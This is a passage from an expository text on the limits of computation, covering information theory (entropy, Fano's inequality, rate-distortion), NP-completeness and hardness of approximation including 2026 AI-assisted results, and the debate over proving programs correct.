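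Guessing at random does not help. A reader that answers "6" for a random 60% of the files will, on average, get 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of them right. It may sometimes do better by luck, but a random reader is a mixture of fixed ones, so its average cannot be higher than the best of theirs. If some cases arise more often than others, the same proof works with probabilities in place of counts. The ceiling therefore depends on who sends in the forms. At an office where the correct answer is "8" for 90% of the files, the ceiling is 90%, but the reader that always answers "6", the best possible at the first office, would be right only 10% of the time.

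For any single yes-or-no case, some algorithm gives the right answer. But when two cases with different correct answers have the same encoding, every reader must be wrong about at least one of them, even a reader that could solve the halting problem. The ceiling also gives an error rate if we know how common the different cases are.

The proof requires that the reader's entire input be the same in both cases. If the record also contains the total of a column, the reader may be able to use it to work out whether the unclear digit was a 6 or an 8. Shannon estimated that ordinary English is about half redundant. One way to measure this was to delete letters from a text and count how many a person could restore. Because of this redundancy, a reader can often correct a misread letter in a sentence, but usually cannot correct a misread digit in a list of unrelated amounts.

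### Entropy and the data processing inequality

Shannon measured uncertainty with a quantity called entropy. If the possible answers have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ bits. It is zero when one answer is certain and highest when all are equally likely. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a choice among eight equally likely answers has 3 bits. For the hundred files, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the entropy is about 0.97 bits.

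The conditional entropy H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about the answer X left after a reader sees the code Y. Subtracting it from H(X) gives the mutual information I(X;Y), which is how much a reader learns about the answer from the code. For the files with 6 or 8, the reader learns nothing from the code, so I(X;Y) is zero, even though the reader can be right 60% of the time.

*A Mathematical Theory of Communication* uses an example to show that the share of symbols received correctly does not measure the information received. A line carries 1,000 binary symbols a second, and noise flips 1% of them. The line transmits 919 bits of information a second, not 990, because the recipient does not know which symbols are wrong. Identifying the ten or so errors in each second would take another 81 bits. If the line were so noisy that the output had nothing to do with the input, half the symbols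 would still be right by chance, but the line would transmit no information.

Under the data processing inequality, processing a code cannot add information about the original. If a program computes Z from a code Y and has no other access to the original X, then I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y). Shannon included this result in an appendix and noted that it also holds for operations with a random element. Once Y is known, Z adds no information about X, so Y and Z together carry exactly I(X;Y) bits about X. Together they must carry at least as much as Z alone, so Z cannot carry more than Y. Sharpening a scanned page may make it look better, but the sharpened page contains no more information about the original than the scan did.

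### Why processing still helps real classifiers

Engineers nevertheless clean up images before classifying them, and often get better results. Turgeman and Tirer (2025) examine why in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?* They start with the Bayes classifier, an ideal classifier that uses the true probabilities to pick the most likely answer for each input. For problems with two possible answers, they prove that no processing of the input can lower this classifier's error rate.

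A real classifier learns from a limited number of examples. In Turgeman and Tirer's model, each case is a list of d numbers, and the cases in each class are scattered around a centre. The classifier estimates the two centres by averaging N labelled examples of each class, then assigns a new case to the nearer centre. Each of the d numbers adds some error to these estimates, even if it has nothing to do with the class. The processing step reduces each list to k numbers while keeping the two centres equally far apart. According to their approximate formula, this lowers the error rate for any finite number of examples, as long as both classes have equally many.

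The effect can be large. With lists of 2,000 numbers, ten labelled examples of each class, and centres four standard deviations apart, the formula gives an error rate of about 35% without processing and about 10% if the step cuts the lists to 100 numbers. The Bayes classifier would have an error rate of 2.3% in both cases. The improvement is consistent with the inequality, because the original lists already contained the information and the classifier was using it badly. The processing step also draws on extra data, since engineers can use many unlabelled examples to work out which numbers to combine.

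Turgeman and Tirer found similar trends when they tried denoising and learned encodings with neural networks on standard image collections. A supplier who reports that image enhancement made a system more accurate may therefore be right. But enhancement cannot separate a 6 from an 8 once both have the same code, so any gain must come from other cases.

### Fano's inequality

Fano's inequality gives a minimum error rate for a given amount of remaining uncertainty. Fano proposed it in 1952 and formally published it in 1961, according to *Analytical Bounds between Entropy and Error Probability in Binary Classifications* (2012). If there are M possible answers and a reader's error rate is e, then

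H(X|Y) ≤ h(e) + e log₂(M − 1),

where h(e) is the entropy of an event that has probability e.

The lecture notes *Information Theory* explain the proof as a series of questions. Suppose the reader has made a guess and wants to find the true answer. The reader first asks whether the guess is right, and the reply gives at most h(e) bits on average. If the guess is wrong, which happens in a share e of cases, M − 1 answers remain, and identifying the true one takes at most log₂(M − 1) bits. Together the replies determine the answer, so the initial uncertainty is at most h(e) + e log₂(M − 1) bits.

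Because h(e) is never more than 1, a simpler version follows: e ≥ (H(X|Y) − 1)/log₂ M. *Information Transfer Rate in BCIs* (2023), a paper on brain–computer interfaces, uses this version to calculate a limit on how reliably a device can identify what its user has selected.

Suppose a benefit has eight equally likely bands, so there are 3 bits of uncertainty about which band a household belongs in. The record shows only whether the household is in the upper four bands or the lower four, which supplies 1 bit and leaves 2. The simpler version of Fano's inequality gives a lower bound on the error rate of (2 − 1)/3, or one third, and the full version gives about 37%. The true minimum is 75%, because the record leaves four equally likely bands and a reader who picks one will be wrong three times out of four.

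The inequality gives such a low figure because it has to hold for every encoding that leaves 2 bits of uncertainty. Another encoding might leave one band with a probability of 63% and divide the other 37% equally among the remaining seven. That also comes to 2 bits, but a reader who picks the most probable band will be wrong only 37% of the time. The inequality is exact only when the probabilities follow this pattern. *Thermodynamic optimization of finite-time feedback protocols for Markov jump systems* (2025) also notes that the traditional bound is not generally achievable, and uses a tighter version that takes the probabilities of the answers into account. There are also upper bounds on the best reader's error rate, which Kovalevskij may have been the first to derive, in 1965. With 2 bits of uncertainty left, that rate can be anywhere from 37% to 75%, so a figure for lost information does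 not determine how many decisions will be wrong.

The simpler version is useless when there are two possible answers. For the files that record 6 or 8, it gives a minimum error rate below zero. *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (2019) recommends the full version in such cases. Here M − 1 is 1, whose logarithm is zero, so the full inequality reduces to h(e) ≥ 0.97. The error rate e is therefore at least 40%, which exactly matches the accuracy ceiling of 60%.

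### Choosing what to discard

Some loss is unavoidable when a case involves continuous quantities such as sound or light, because an exact value would take infinitely many bits. Shannon therefore asked, in the last part of his 1948 paper, how many bits an approximate copy needs. The answer depends on a measure of distortion, a number for how bad it is to receive y when the original was x. His examples include the squared difference between two signals and, for speech, the share of words a listener misunderstands.

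Shannon developed the idea into rate-distortion theory in a 1959 paper. The rate-distortion function R(D) gives the smallest number of bits per symbol that can keep average distortion to D. For example, distortion in a long file of random 0s and 1s can be measured as the share of wrong symbols. Halving the file by keeping every second symbol and guessing the rest would make 25% of the symbols wrong. The theory shows that the best possible code of that size would get only about 11% wrong. Berger and Gibson (1998) write in *Lossy source coding* that the theory had relatively little influence on practical systems for its first 25 years. It now underlies the JPEG, MPEG and MP3 formats (IEEE, *Rate-distortion*).

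A code can be optimal for its measure of distortion and still discard the detail that a decision depends on. On a scanned page of a million black or white pixels, changing 20 pixels can close the gap in a 6 and turn it into an 8. If distortion is the share of wrong pixels, this change adds 0.002%, while removing 1,000 single-pixel specks of dust adds 0.1%, so cleaning the page counts as fifty times worse than changing the digit. Image compressors built from neural networks also depend on the distortion measure their designers choose.

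A distortion measure that gave wrong digits a very heavy weight, or ruled them out completely, would help. Standard theory limits only the average distortion, so it allows rare but serious mistakes. *Rate-distortion Theory with Non-finite Distortion Measures* (2014) extends the theory to measures that strictly forbid certain reconstructions. The designer still has to know which details matter. Someone who chose the boxes on a form for one benefit may not have known that another office would later use the record to decide heating grants.

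Lin and colleagues describe the same problem in systems that answer questions about images. Such a system first turns an image into visual tokens, lists of numbers that a language model can process. To save computing time, some systems then compress hundreds of these tokens into a few, or even one. Compression might preserve a building's shape but lose the small address on its wall. If two images with different addresses end up with identical tokens, no change to the language model can make it answer correctly about both. Changing the compressor might fix this without using more tokens.

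They illustrate this with a case that consists of two bits, x₁ and x₂, and an encoder that can output only one bit. If the encoder outputs x₁, nobody can answer a question about x₂ from the encoding. Switching the output to x₂ makes that question answerable, but questions about x₁ no longer are. The encoding is the same length either way, so its length does not show whether it contains the relevant fact.

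Lin and colleagues also propose a repair procedure in which a language model edits part of the compressor. They would test each edit by counting the answers it fixes and the answers it breaks on images not used to make it, then comparing these counts with those for random edits of the same size. They report no repairs, so it is not known whether the procedure works. They also warn that when two images produce similar but not identical tokens, the information that distinguishes the images may still be there, and a better language model might be able to use it.

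### Why the output gives no warning

A user who sees only the output often cannot detect an error caused by a collision. Suppose a system prints "6" for a file that says 6 and for a file that says 8, because both have the same code. Any test the user applies to the output must give the same result for both files, so it either raises a false alarm for the first or misses the error in the second. A confidence score that the system calculates from the code is also the same for both. A second program that reads the same record doesn't help either, since both programs may make the same error.

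Even if this argument is right, users may still be able to suspect a problem. If a system preserves a smudged digit, its user can see that the digit is unclear. That warning is lost if the system replaces the smudge with a clean digit, which is how some Xerox scanners printed wrong numbers in sharp type. A user who notices that a hundred files in a row contain no 8s could also infer that the encoder is faulty, but not which 40 files are wrong. An engineer who knows that 6 and 8 share a code can make the system abstain whenever that code appears, but the engineer learns about the shared code by studying the encoder, not from the output.

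A checksum can reveal that a stored record has changed, but not that it was wrong from the start. It is a short number that a program computes from a file and stores with it. If a later computation gives a different result, the file has changed. A simple version adds up the digits and keeps the last digit of the sum. Suppose a form says 481. If the scanner stores 481, the checksum is 3, from 4 + 8 + 1 = 13. If a disk fault later turns the 8 into a 6, the sum becomes 11 and the checksum 1, which reveals the fault. But if the scanner misreads the form as 461, it computes a checksum of 1 from the wrong digits, and every later check succeeds. A longer checksum or a digital signature has the same weakness, because it is also computed from the stored record rather than the paper form.

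A check digit that is already on the paper can expose the mistake. International bank account numbers include two digits that the bank calculates from the others, so a misread digit usually makes the number invalid. This works because the extra digits carry information from before the scan. Shannon proved how much extra information is needed to correct almost all the errors. He imagined an observer who sees both the original and received messages and sends corrections over a separate line, which must carry at least H(X|Y) bits per message. For the hundred files that is about 97 bits, almost as many as the 100 it would have taken to give each file one extra bit distinguishing a 6 from an 8.

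## 1971 to 2001: questions that take too long to answer exactly

A program with a complete record of a case and an algorithm that is always right can still fail because the algorithm takes longer than anyone can wait. In the 1970s computer scientists began to work out which problems have this difficulty, and by 2001 they had shown that finding an approximate answer is often no easier than finding an exact one. Nearly all of these results assume that P ≠ NP, a conjecture that was still open on 3 December 2026, although AI systems had settled several related conjectures that autumn, some of them contrary to what most experts expected.

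### Exponential growth

*On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) introduces the problem with a salad bar. Judging n ingredients separately takes n judgements, but it doesn't guarantee the best salad, because sun-dried tomatoes and pineapple may both taste good and be horrible together. To be certain of the best salad, a customer has to consider all 2ⁿ − 1 combinations. With 30 ingredients that is 1,073,741,823 salads, or 34 years at one salad a second.

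A computer that tries a billion salads a second takes about one second for 30 ingredients, but each additional ingredient doubles the time. The table compares this search with an algorithm that takes n³ steps on the same computer.

| Number of items (n) | Time for n³ steps | Time for 2ⁿ steps |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.03 milliseconds | 1 second |
| 50 | 0.1 milliseconds | 13 days |
| 60 | 0.2 milliseconds | 37 years |
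| 100 | 1 millisecond | 40 trillion years |

Stenseke's figure of 37 billion years for 60 ingredients assumes a rate of one salad a second. Faster hardware helps very little, because a computer a thousand times as fast could handle only about ten more ingredients in the same time.

Theorists therefore count a problem as tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning in at most about nᶜ steps for some fixed number c. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that have such an algorithm. The boundary is crude, since an algorithm that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps is polynomial but too slow to use. It works fairly well in practice because most known polynomial algorithms have small exponents.

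### Cook, Levin and Karp

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every yes answer has a short certificate that a program can check in polynomial time. The name stands for "nondeterministic polynomial", and the class includes every problem in P. Lance Fortnow's post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other (a clique). If somebody supplies 300 names, a program can check them by looking up 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a way to find the names that is significantly faster than trying all the groups of 300.

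In 1971 Stephen Cook of the University of Toronto proved that satisfiability, or SAT, is at least as hard as every other problem in NP. The problem is to decide whether a formula made of true-or-false variables joined by "and", "or" and "not" is true for some choice of values. Leonid Levin found much the same result independently in the Soviet Union and published it in 1973.

The proof resembles Turing's reduction of 1936, which described a machine's run in a formula of first-order logic. A program that checks a certificate finishes within a polynomial number of steps, so a much simpler kind of formula can describe its entire run, with variables for the contents of its memory at each step. This formula can be made true exactly when some certificate passes the check. A fast algorithm for SAT would therefore solve every problem in NP quickly.

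A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it in polynomial time, and NP-complete if it is also in NP itself. In 1972 Richard Karp of the University of California, Berkeley, showed that 21 familiar problems are NP-complete, including clique and the imaginary divorce court's task of dividing a list of valued items into two shares of equal value. Researchers have since added tens of thousands more, including verifying simple properties of neural networks. A fast algorithm for any NP-complete problem would give fast algorithms for all of them.

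The reduction to Clique, for example, starts from 3-SAT. In this version of SAT, the formula is a list of clauses with three entries each, such as "a or b or not c", and every clause has to be true.

1. For each clause, invent three people, one for each entry. A formula with 100 clauses gives 300 people.
2. Make two people friends if they come from different clauses and their entries don't contradict each other. "c" and "not c" are not friends.
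3. Ask whether there are 100 people who are all friends.

If some choice of values makes every clause true, each clause has at least one true entry. Taking one from each clause gives 100 people who are all friends, because true entries cannot contradict each other. Conversely, 100 mutual friends must come from 100 different clauses, and setting all their entries to true satisfies the formula. The translation takes a fraction of a second, so a fast program for cliques would also give a fast program for 3-SAT.

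### How a deadline turns slowness into error

A slow, exact algorithm makes no mistakes if its users can wait for it to finish. Suppose a hospital wants to know within a minute whether any staff roster satisfies all its nurses' requests. Its program checks a billion rosters a second, so it can check 60 billion before the deadline. If there are 36 yes-or-no choices to make and exactly one roster works, the program has an 87% chance of finding it by checking rosters in random order. With 40 choices the chance is 5%, and with 50 it is about 0.005%. If the program has to give an answer and prints "no roster exists" when time runs out, nearly all its answers in such cases with 50 choices will be wrong.

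When the program answers yes, it provides a roster that anyone can check, but when it answers no because time ran out, it provides no evidence. A nurse can then show that the answer is wrong only by finding a roster that works. If the program has searched every possibility, it could print a proof that no roster exists, but for many NP-complete problems the shortest known proofs that there is no solution are exponentially long.

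A cleverer program would do far better than this one, but if P ≠ NP, every polynomial-time program that must answer yes or no to each SAT formula is wrong about infinitely many of them, for the same reason as with an undecidable problem.

### Diagnosis with Bayesian networks

Doctors and mechanics reason from effects back to causes. In the 1980s computer scientists developed Bayesian networks, a compact way for programs to do this with probabilities. A Bayesian network is a diagram with arrows from causes to their direct effects, and a table for each variable giving its probability for every combination of its direct causes. *Probabilistic Inferences in Bayesian Networks* (Ding, 2010) uses the standard example of a wet pavement. Rain or a sprinkler can make the pavement wet, and a wet pavement may be slippery.

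A complete list of probabilities for 30 yes-or-no variables has about a billion entries. With the diagram, the program needs at most 240 if no variable has more than three direct causes. But a diagnosis requires the probability of a cause given everything observed. The direct formula for this adds up a term for every combination of values of the remaining variables, so 40 unobserved yes-or-no variables give about a trillion terms. The program can't treat the causes one at a time either, because evidence for one cause of an effect can change the probability of another. If the pavement is wet, learning that it has rained makes it less likely that the sprinkler was on.

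Gregory Cooper, a specialist in medical computing, proved in 1990 that computing these probabilities exactly is NP-hard because, as Ding notes, a network can express satisfiability. In a network for a 3-SAT formula, each of the formula's n variables is a fair coin toss, and each clause has a node that is true if at least one of its three entries is true. Further nodes combine the clauses two at a time until a last node is true only if every clause is. The probability that the last node is true is the number of solutions divided by 2ⁿ, so it is above zero exactly when the formula has a solution.

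If a formula with 40 variables has one solution, the probability of the last node is about one in a trillion instead of zero. No treatment depends on that difference, so Cooper's theorem may seem to matter little to a doctor. A program can estimate the probability to within one percentage point, 95% of the time, by simulating the coin tosses about 10,000 times. Approximation is therefore easy if an error of one percentage point is acceptable and nobody has observed anything yet.

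In 1993 Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved that it is NP-hard to estimate the probability of a cause given some observations, if the estimate must be within a fixed error smaller than 0.5 for every Bayesian network. An error of at most 0.5 is trivial to guarantee, because a program can always print "50%". If a randomised program could reliably meet the stricter guarantee in polynomial time, every problem in NP would have a fast randomised algorithm, which most theorists think very unlikely.

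A small addition to Cooper's network shows why. Add a disease that a patient has with probability one half, ten more fair coins, and a test that comes out positive in only two situations:

- The patient has the disease, and the coin tosses for the variables satisfy the formula.
- The patient does not have the disease, the coin tosses make every variable true, and the ten extra coins all land heads.

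Suppose the test is positive. If the formula has no solution, only the second situation is possible, so the probability of disease is zero. If the formula has s solutions, the first situation is 1,024 × s times as likely as the second, so the probability of disease is more than 99.9%. A program whose estimates were always within 0.49 of the true probability would therefore reveal whether the formula has a solution. With enough extra coins, the same is true for any error limit below 0.5.

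If P ≠ NP, any program that always produces its diagnosis in polynomial time is badly wrong for some networks. It could tell a doctor that a disease is unlikely when the disease is almost certain. Unlike a roster, a reported probability of 3% cannot be checked by inspection.

### Settling for most of the clauses

Optimisation problems allow a different kind of compromise. A program that can't satisfy every clause of a 3-SAT formula might still satisfy most of them. When the three variables in a clause are different, only one of their eight possible combinations of values makes the clause false, so random guessing satisfies 7/8 of such clauses on average. A program can guarantee at least this share by fixing the variables one at a time, each time choosing the value that gives the higher expected number of satisfied clauses if the remaining variables are guessed at random.

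Johan Håstad of the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm proved that it is NP-hard to guarantee satisfying any fixed fraction of clauses above 7/8, even for formulas in which every clause can be satisfied. He announced the result in 1997 and published it in full in 2001. If P ≠ NP, no fast algorithm can satisfy at least 88% of the clauses in every such formula.

The proof builds on the PCP ("probabilistically checkable proof") theorem of 1992. The theorem shows that one can rewrite a certificate for any NP problem in a longer form, so that a checker that reads only a few randomly chosen bits has a good chance of catching a false one. In Håstad's construction, each random check is a clause about three bits. If a valid certificate exists, it satisfies all the clauses, and if none exists, every assignment violates nearly an eighth of them. A program guaranteed to satisfy 88% of the clauses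 whenever all of them can be satisfied could therefore determine whether a valid certificate exists.

Some NP-hard problems are much easier to approximate than others. In polynomial time, a program can fill a rucksack with items worth at least 99% of the best possible total, but approximating the size of a network's largest clique, even roughly, is NP-hard in general. For many other problems, the exact limit on approximation depended on the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. OpenAI published a proof of it on 6 October 2026. According to Aaronson (2026), in *Shtetl-Optimized*, the conjecture implies that even a slight improvement on a standard method is NP-hard for a range of problems. One of these is dividing a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them, for which the standard method guarantees about 87.8% of the maximum.

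### Moral decisions

Stenseke mainly asks whether a machine could always make the right moral decision. Stenseke examines theories that judge actions by their outcomes, by rules or by the character of whoever acts, and finds that most of the problems they pose are intractable and some are undecidable. Choosing the best plan raises the same difficulty with combinations as the salad bar, since an action that does good by itself may do harm together with another. Working out what would cause what raises the difficulty with probabilities. Using rules avoids some of the search through outcomes, but general rules and the logic needed to apply them create other difficulties. Stenseke concludes that "perfect moral machines are impossible".

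This is right if "perfect" means the best answer in every possible case within a reasonable time, although the parts of the argument that use NP-hardness assume that P ≠ NP. But a driverless ambulance doesn't need to be perfect in that sense. It has a few seconds to choose from a limited number of routes, and the theorems don't show how often it will choose badly. Stenseke accepts that decision makers will have to settle for "good enough", which seems the more useful conclusion.

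### Hard problems that programs solve anyway

Programs solve very large SAT formulas every day. Since the late 1990s the best solvers have used conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL). The solver picks a value for one variable and derives the other values that follow. When it reaches a contradiction, it identifies the choices that caused it, adds a clause that forbids that combination, then backs up and continues. One learned clause can rule out a vast number of assignments. Chip designers have used such solvers on formulas with hundreds of thousands of variables, and sometimes millions, which is far too many to try every assignment.

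One reason SAT solvers work in practice is that hard formulas may be uncommon. David Mitchell, Bart Selman and Hector Levesque found in 1992 that random 3-SAT formulas are hardest when they have about 4.3 clauses per variable. With many fewer clauses, almost any sensible search finds a solution, and with many more, contradictions turn up sooner. Formulas from chip design also have a lot of regular structure that a solver can exploit. This is reassuring only if nobody is deliberately choosing hard formulas. Modern encryption depends on being able to produce hard NP problems at will, so its security requires more than P ≠ NP.

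Restricting the problem can remove the difficulty. If every clause has two entries instead of three, an algorithm can decide satisfiability in time proportional to the length of the formula. Exact diagnosis is also fast if a Bayesian network has at most one path between any two variables. In 1997 Dagum and Luby showed that a randomised algorithm can approximate probabilities quickly when no table contains values close to zero and there are only a few observations. The ten-coin network fails the first condition because its tables contain many zeros, and a positive test is so rare that a simulation would almost never produce one.

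Real medical networks lie in between. QMR-DT, a well-known network from around 1990, links about 600 diseases to about 4,000 symptoms and test results. David Heckerman's exact algorithm for networks of this type takes time that doubles with each positive finding but grows only slowly with the number of diseases. It is therefore practical for a patient with five positive findings but not for one with fifty.

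Some randomised algorithms make mistakes by design. One round of the Miller–Rabin test for prime numbers, which uses random choices, mistakes a composite number for a prime with a probability of at most 1/4. After 40 independent rounds, the probability is below one in 10²⁴. These bounds hold for every composite number, even one that an adversary has picked, because the randomness is in the program, not in the numbers tested. When a program can err in both directions, one can run it several times and take the majority answer. If each run is wrong 10% of the time, the majority of three independent runs is wrong 2.8% of the time.

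Repeating the run therefore makes this kind of error negligible with very little extra computation. This works only when each run has a fixed advantage over guessing on every case, and nobody has found a fast algorithm with that advantage for an NP-complete problem. If the hospital's program always starts with the same misleading shortcut, running it again will give the same wrong answer.

### Proved and conjectured lower bounds

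A lower bound is a minimum time that every algorithm for a problem needs. The time hierarchy theorem of 1965 shows that some problems require exponential time, and Fischer and Rabin proved that deciding statements in the arithmetic of addition is one of them. The salad bar is a simpler case. If a program can learn how a salad tastes only by tasting it, and the taste of one salad reveals nothing about any other, then the program must taste every salad to be sure of finding the best.

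Other proofs cover only a restricted type of algorithm. In 1985 Armin Haken considered a formula stating that n + 1 pigeons fit into n holes with no two sharing a hole, which is impossible. He proved that the type of step-by-step reasoning behind CDCL needs exponentially many steps to show this. Solvers that use only this reasoning are therefore impractically slow on the formula for large n, whether or not P equals NP. A method that can count pigeons and holes shows the impossibility quickly.

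For most practical problems no such proof exists. In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016), Fortnow explained that researchers relied on assumptions because they lacked the tools to prove strong lower bounds. He accepted that some of these assumptions might be false but did not expect anyone to disprove them soon. Ten years later AI systems had settled most of the best-known assumptions.

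| Conjecture | What it states | Status on 3 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 3SUM hypothesis | Deciding whether three of n numbers add up to zero takes about n² steps | False (October 2026) |
| All-pairs shortest paths hypothesis | Finding the shortest distance between every two of n places takes about n³ steps | False (October 2026) |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis | 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2ᶜⁿ steps, for some fixed c above zero | False (October 2026) |
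| Unique Games Conjecture | A certain approximation problem is NP-hard | True (October 2026) |
| VP ≠ VNP | Some polynomials that are easy to define need enormous formulas of additions and multiplications | True (November 2026) |
| P ≠ NP | Some problems with quickly checkable solutions have no fast algorithm | Open |

*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refutes both the 3SUM and the shortest-paths hypotheses, with algorithms that take about n^1.9992 and n^2.9995 steps respectively. Researchers had long known how to translate both problems into one about triangles in networks, which amounts to computing selected entries in a product of two large tables of numbers. They had taken these translations as evidence that the triangle problem was hard. Anthropic's model Claude discovered the method behind the new algorithms by adapting a multiplication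 method from 1982 to skip work needed only for the unwanted entries. The triangle problem could then be solved faster than expected, and the known translations gave faster algorithms for the two original problems.

Theorists had earlier proved that 3SUM needs about n² steps if an algorithm can only compare sums of three of the numbers. That proof is still correct, but it doesn't apply to the new algorithm, which first scrambles the numbers into a form in which it can count triangles.

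In practice the improvement is tiny. For a million numbers, n^1.9992 is about 1% smaller than n². The list would need 2¹²⁵⁰ numbers for the number of steps to halve, and even these figures ignore the overhead of a more complicated algorithm. *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) soon followed with a different algorithm that takes only about five pages to explain, so larger improvements may follow.

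The third refutation has even less practical effect. OpenAI announced on 26 October that 3-SAT does not need exponential time in the sense of the hypothesis, and a day later Anthropic published its own proof in *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). The new algorithms' running time is 2 to the power of something that grows slightly more slowly than n, which is still far more than polynomial. Stefan Szeider of TU Wien calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's version tries every assignment unless the formula has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, too many for any computer to store. Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) predicts that no version of the algorithm will ever beat CDCL.

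The theoretical damage is considerable, because hundreds of papers had used these hypotheses to argue that other problems were hard. Fischer (2026), in *Beyond 3SUM-Hardness for Geometric Problems*, calls the resulting lower bounds "vacuous", though the reductions remain correct. The problems may still be hard, because, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) points out, a false assumption does not make its consequences false. The new 3-SAT algorithm also does not improve on existing algorithms for the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest tour of n cities), because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

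A major result came in November on linear programming, a problem already in P. Linear programming means finding the best values for a set of quantities under constraints such as budgets and capacities, and airlines and factories depend on it. Polynomial algorithms have existed since 1979, but the number of arithmetic steps they needed depended on how many digits the numbers had. Huiberts reports in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that OpenAI found a strongly polynomial algorithm, whose number of steps depends only on how many quantities and constraints there are. Kalai (2026) also covers the discovery in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*. The discovery doesn't make any intractable problem tractable, but whether such an algorithm existed had been one of the two big open questions in optimisation.

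### The status of P versus NP

The refutations weaken one common argument for P ≠ NP, that many clever people have looked for a fast algorithm and failed. People had said the same about 3SUM. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Gasarch published notes from two years earlier, when he believed all three of the refuted hypotheses, mainly for that reason. He had also noted that only about 15 to 20 problems were known to be equivalent to 3SUM, and that no theorem like Cook and Levin's connected it to a whole class. By contrast, a fast algorithm for SAT would solve everything in NP, which makes it much harder to believe in. This is a better argument for P ≠ NP than the failed searches, though not a proof.

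In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), Scott Aaronson, a complexity theorist at the University of Texas at Austin, lowers his confidence that P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, then raises it to 96% after the proof that VP ≠ VNP. These changes are small given that autumn's dramatic results, but they seem about right, since an algorithm that barely beats exponential time is still far from a polynomial one.

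VP ≠ VNP is the closest result so far to P ≠ NP. It concerns the permanent, a sum of many products of entries in a square table of numbers. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that Anthropic's proof rules out every method of computing the permanent using only additions and multiplications, and only polynomially many of them. OpenAI released its own proof on the same day. According to Aaronson, both proofs end with a diagonal argument, the technique behind the 1936 program that does the opposite of what a decider predicts. The result does not settle P versus NP, because a real computer can do more with numbers than add and multiply them.

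Experts disagree about how near a proof that P ≠ NP is. On 25 November, after OpenAI also proved an exact lower bound for multiplying tables of numbers, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he felt for the first time "that a proof of P ≠ NP is not far". Fortnow also believes that P ≠ NP, but on 3 December he wrote in Computational Complexity, "I won't see a proof in my lifetime by man or machine". He argued that a proof would have to rule out every efficient algorithm, including every neural network, and that nobody has a good approach to that. A reader replied that the Kepler conjecture about stacking spheres had once looked just as hopeless, because a proof had to rule out every possible arrangement, but mathematicians proved it.

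The reader has a point, and the proof that VP ≠ VNP strengthens it, because that proof also had to rule out infinitely many methods. But Fortnow wrote his post after the proof appeared, and he may be right that general programs are much harder to rule out than sums and products. Recent predictions about what AI systems cannot prove have soon turned out wrong, which is a reason to distrust confident dates in either direction.

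Solving the P versus NP problem might change less in practice than its fame suggests. Fortnow points out that an algorithm proving P = NP could be too slow to use, and that even if P ≠ NP, solvers and neural networks can still work well on the problems people care about.

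## 1979 to 1996: the dispute over proving programs correct

Rice's theorem rules out a checker that works for every program, but people can still prove that a particular program is correct. In 1969 the British computer scientist Tony Hoare published a logic for such proofs. Its rules connect what is true before an instruction to what is true after it. For example, if x is at least 5 and the program subtracts 5 from x, then x is at least 0 afterwards. By linking these steps, a programmer can prove that a whole program meets its specification, a precise statement of what it should do. Hoare also wanted to prove the correctness of hardware and of compilers, the programs that translate other programs into machine instructions. According to Communications of the ACM, he expected that people could then predict a program's results with a confidence "limited only by the reliability of the electronics".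 Computer scientists and philosophers argued for much of the next three decades about whether proofs could justify that much confidence.

### Proofs that nobody reads

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, the best-known attack on program verification, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued that mathematicians don't believe a theorem just because somebody has written down a proof. The author explains it to colleagues, referees read it, and other people simplify it, generalise the result and use it in their own work. This process exposes mistakes, although it can take years. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw. In a more recent case, an American and a Japanese group announced contradictory results about the same topological object. They exchanged proofs, and neither could find a mistake in the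 other's. A third group then produced a proof that supported the American result.

Program proofs are too long and dull for anyone to give them this kind of attention. De Millo and colleagues imagined a programmer who feeds 300 lines of code into an automatic verifier, comes back hours later to a 20,000-line proof and the message "VERIFIED", and can only take it on faith. They also thought that no verifier would print that message for real software, because its specifications are long, peculiar and always changing. The payroll of the French national railway, for example, had more than 3,000 rates of pay. A proof for one version need not carry over to another that differs by a single line.

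De Millo and colleagues also worried about overconfidence. They compared a decision in the design of Euclid, a programming language intended for verified programs, to the Titanic. Euclid's designers made no special provision for handling errors while a program was running, because they expected verified programs to have none.

Some readers were delighted. Allan Pomerantz, a manager at a company in Philadelphia, wrote in a *Letter to the Editor* that the article was the first he had enjoyed in the journal since 1973, and that it explained why he need not look for proofs of his company's programs. But the article gave less support for its case against verification than for its case about mathematics. As the University of Edinburgh's *Feedback on De Millo et al Paper* points out, the case against verification consisted of informal arguments from experience and one short example of an ugly formula.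 A 1977 conference version of the article had reached a more hopeful conclusion, that program verification could acquire social checks of its own.

A computer can check proofs that are too long and tedious for people to read. A proof checker can be a fairly small program that confirms each step, and many people can examine one checker that is used for thousands of proofs. Mathematicians now use such checkers too. This answers most of the objection about unread proofs, but somebody still has to read the specification and judge whether it describes what the program should do.

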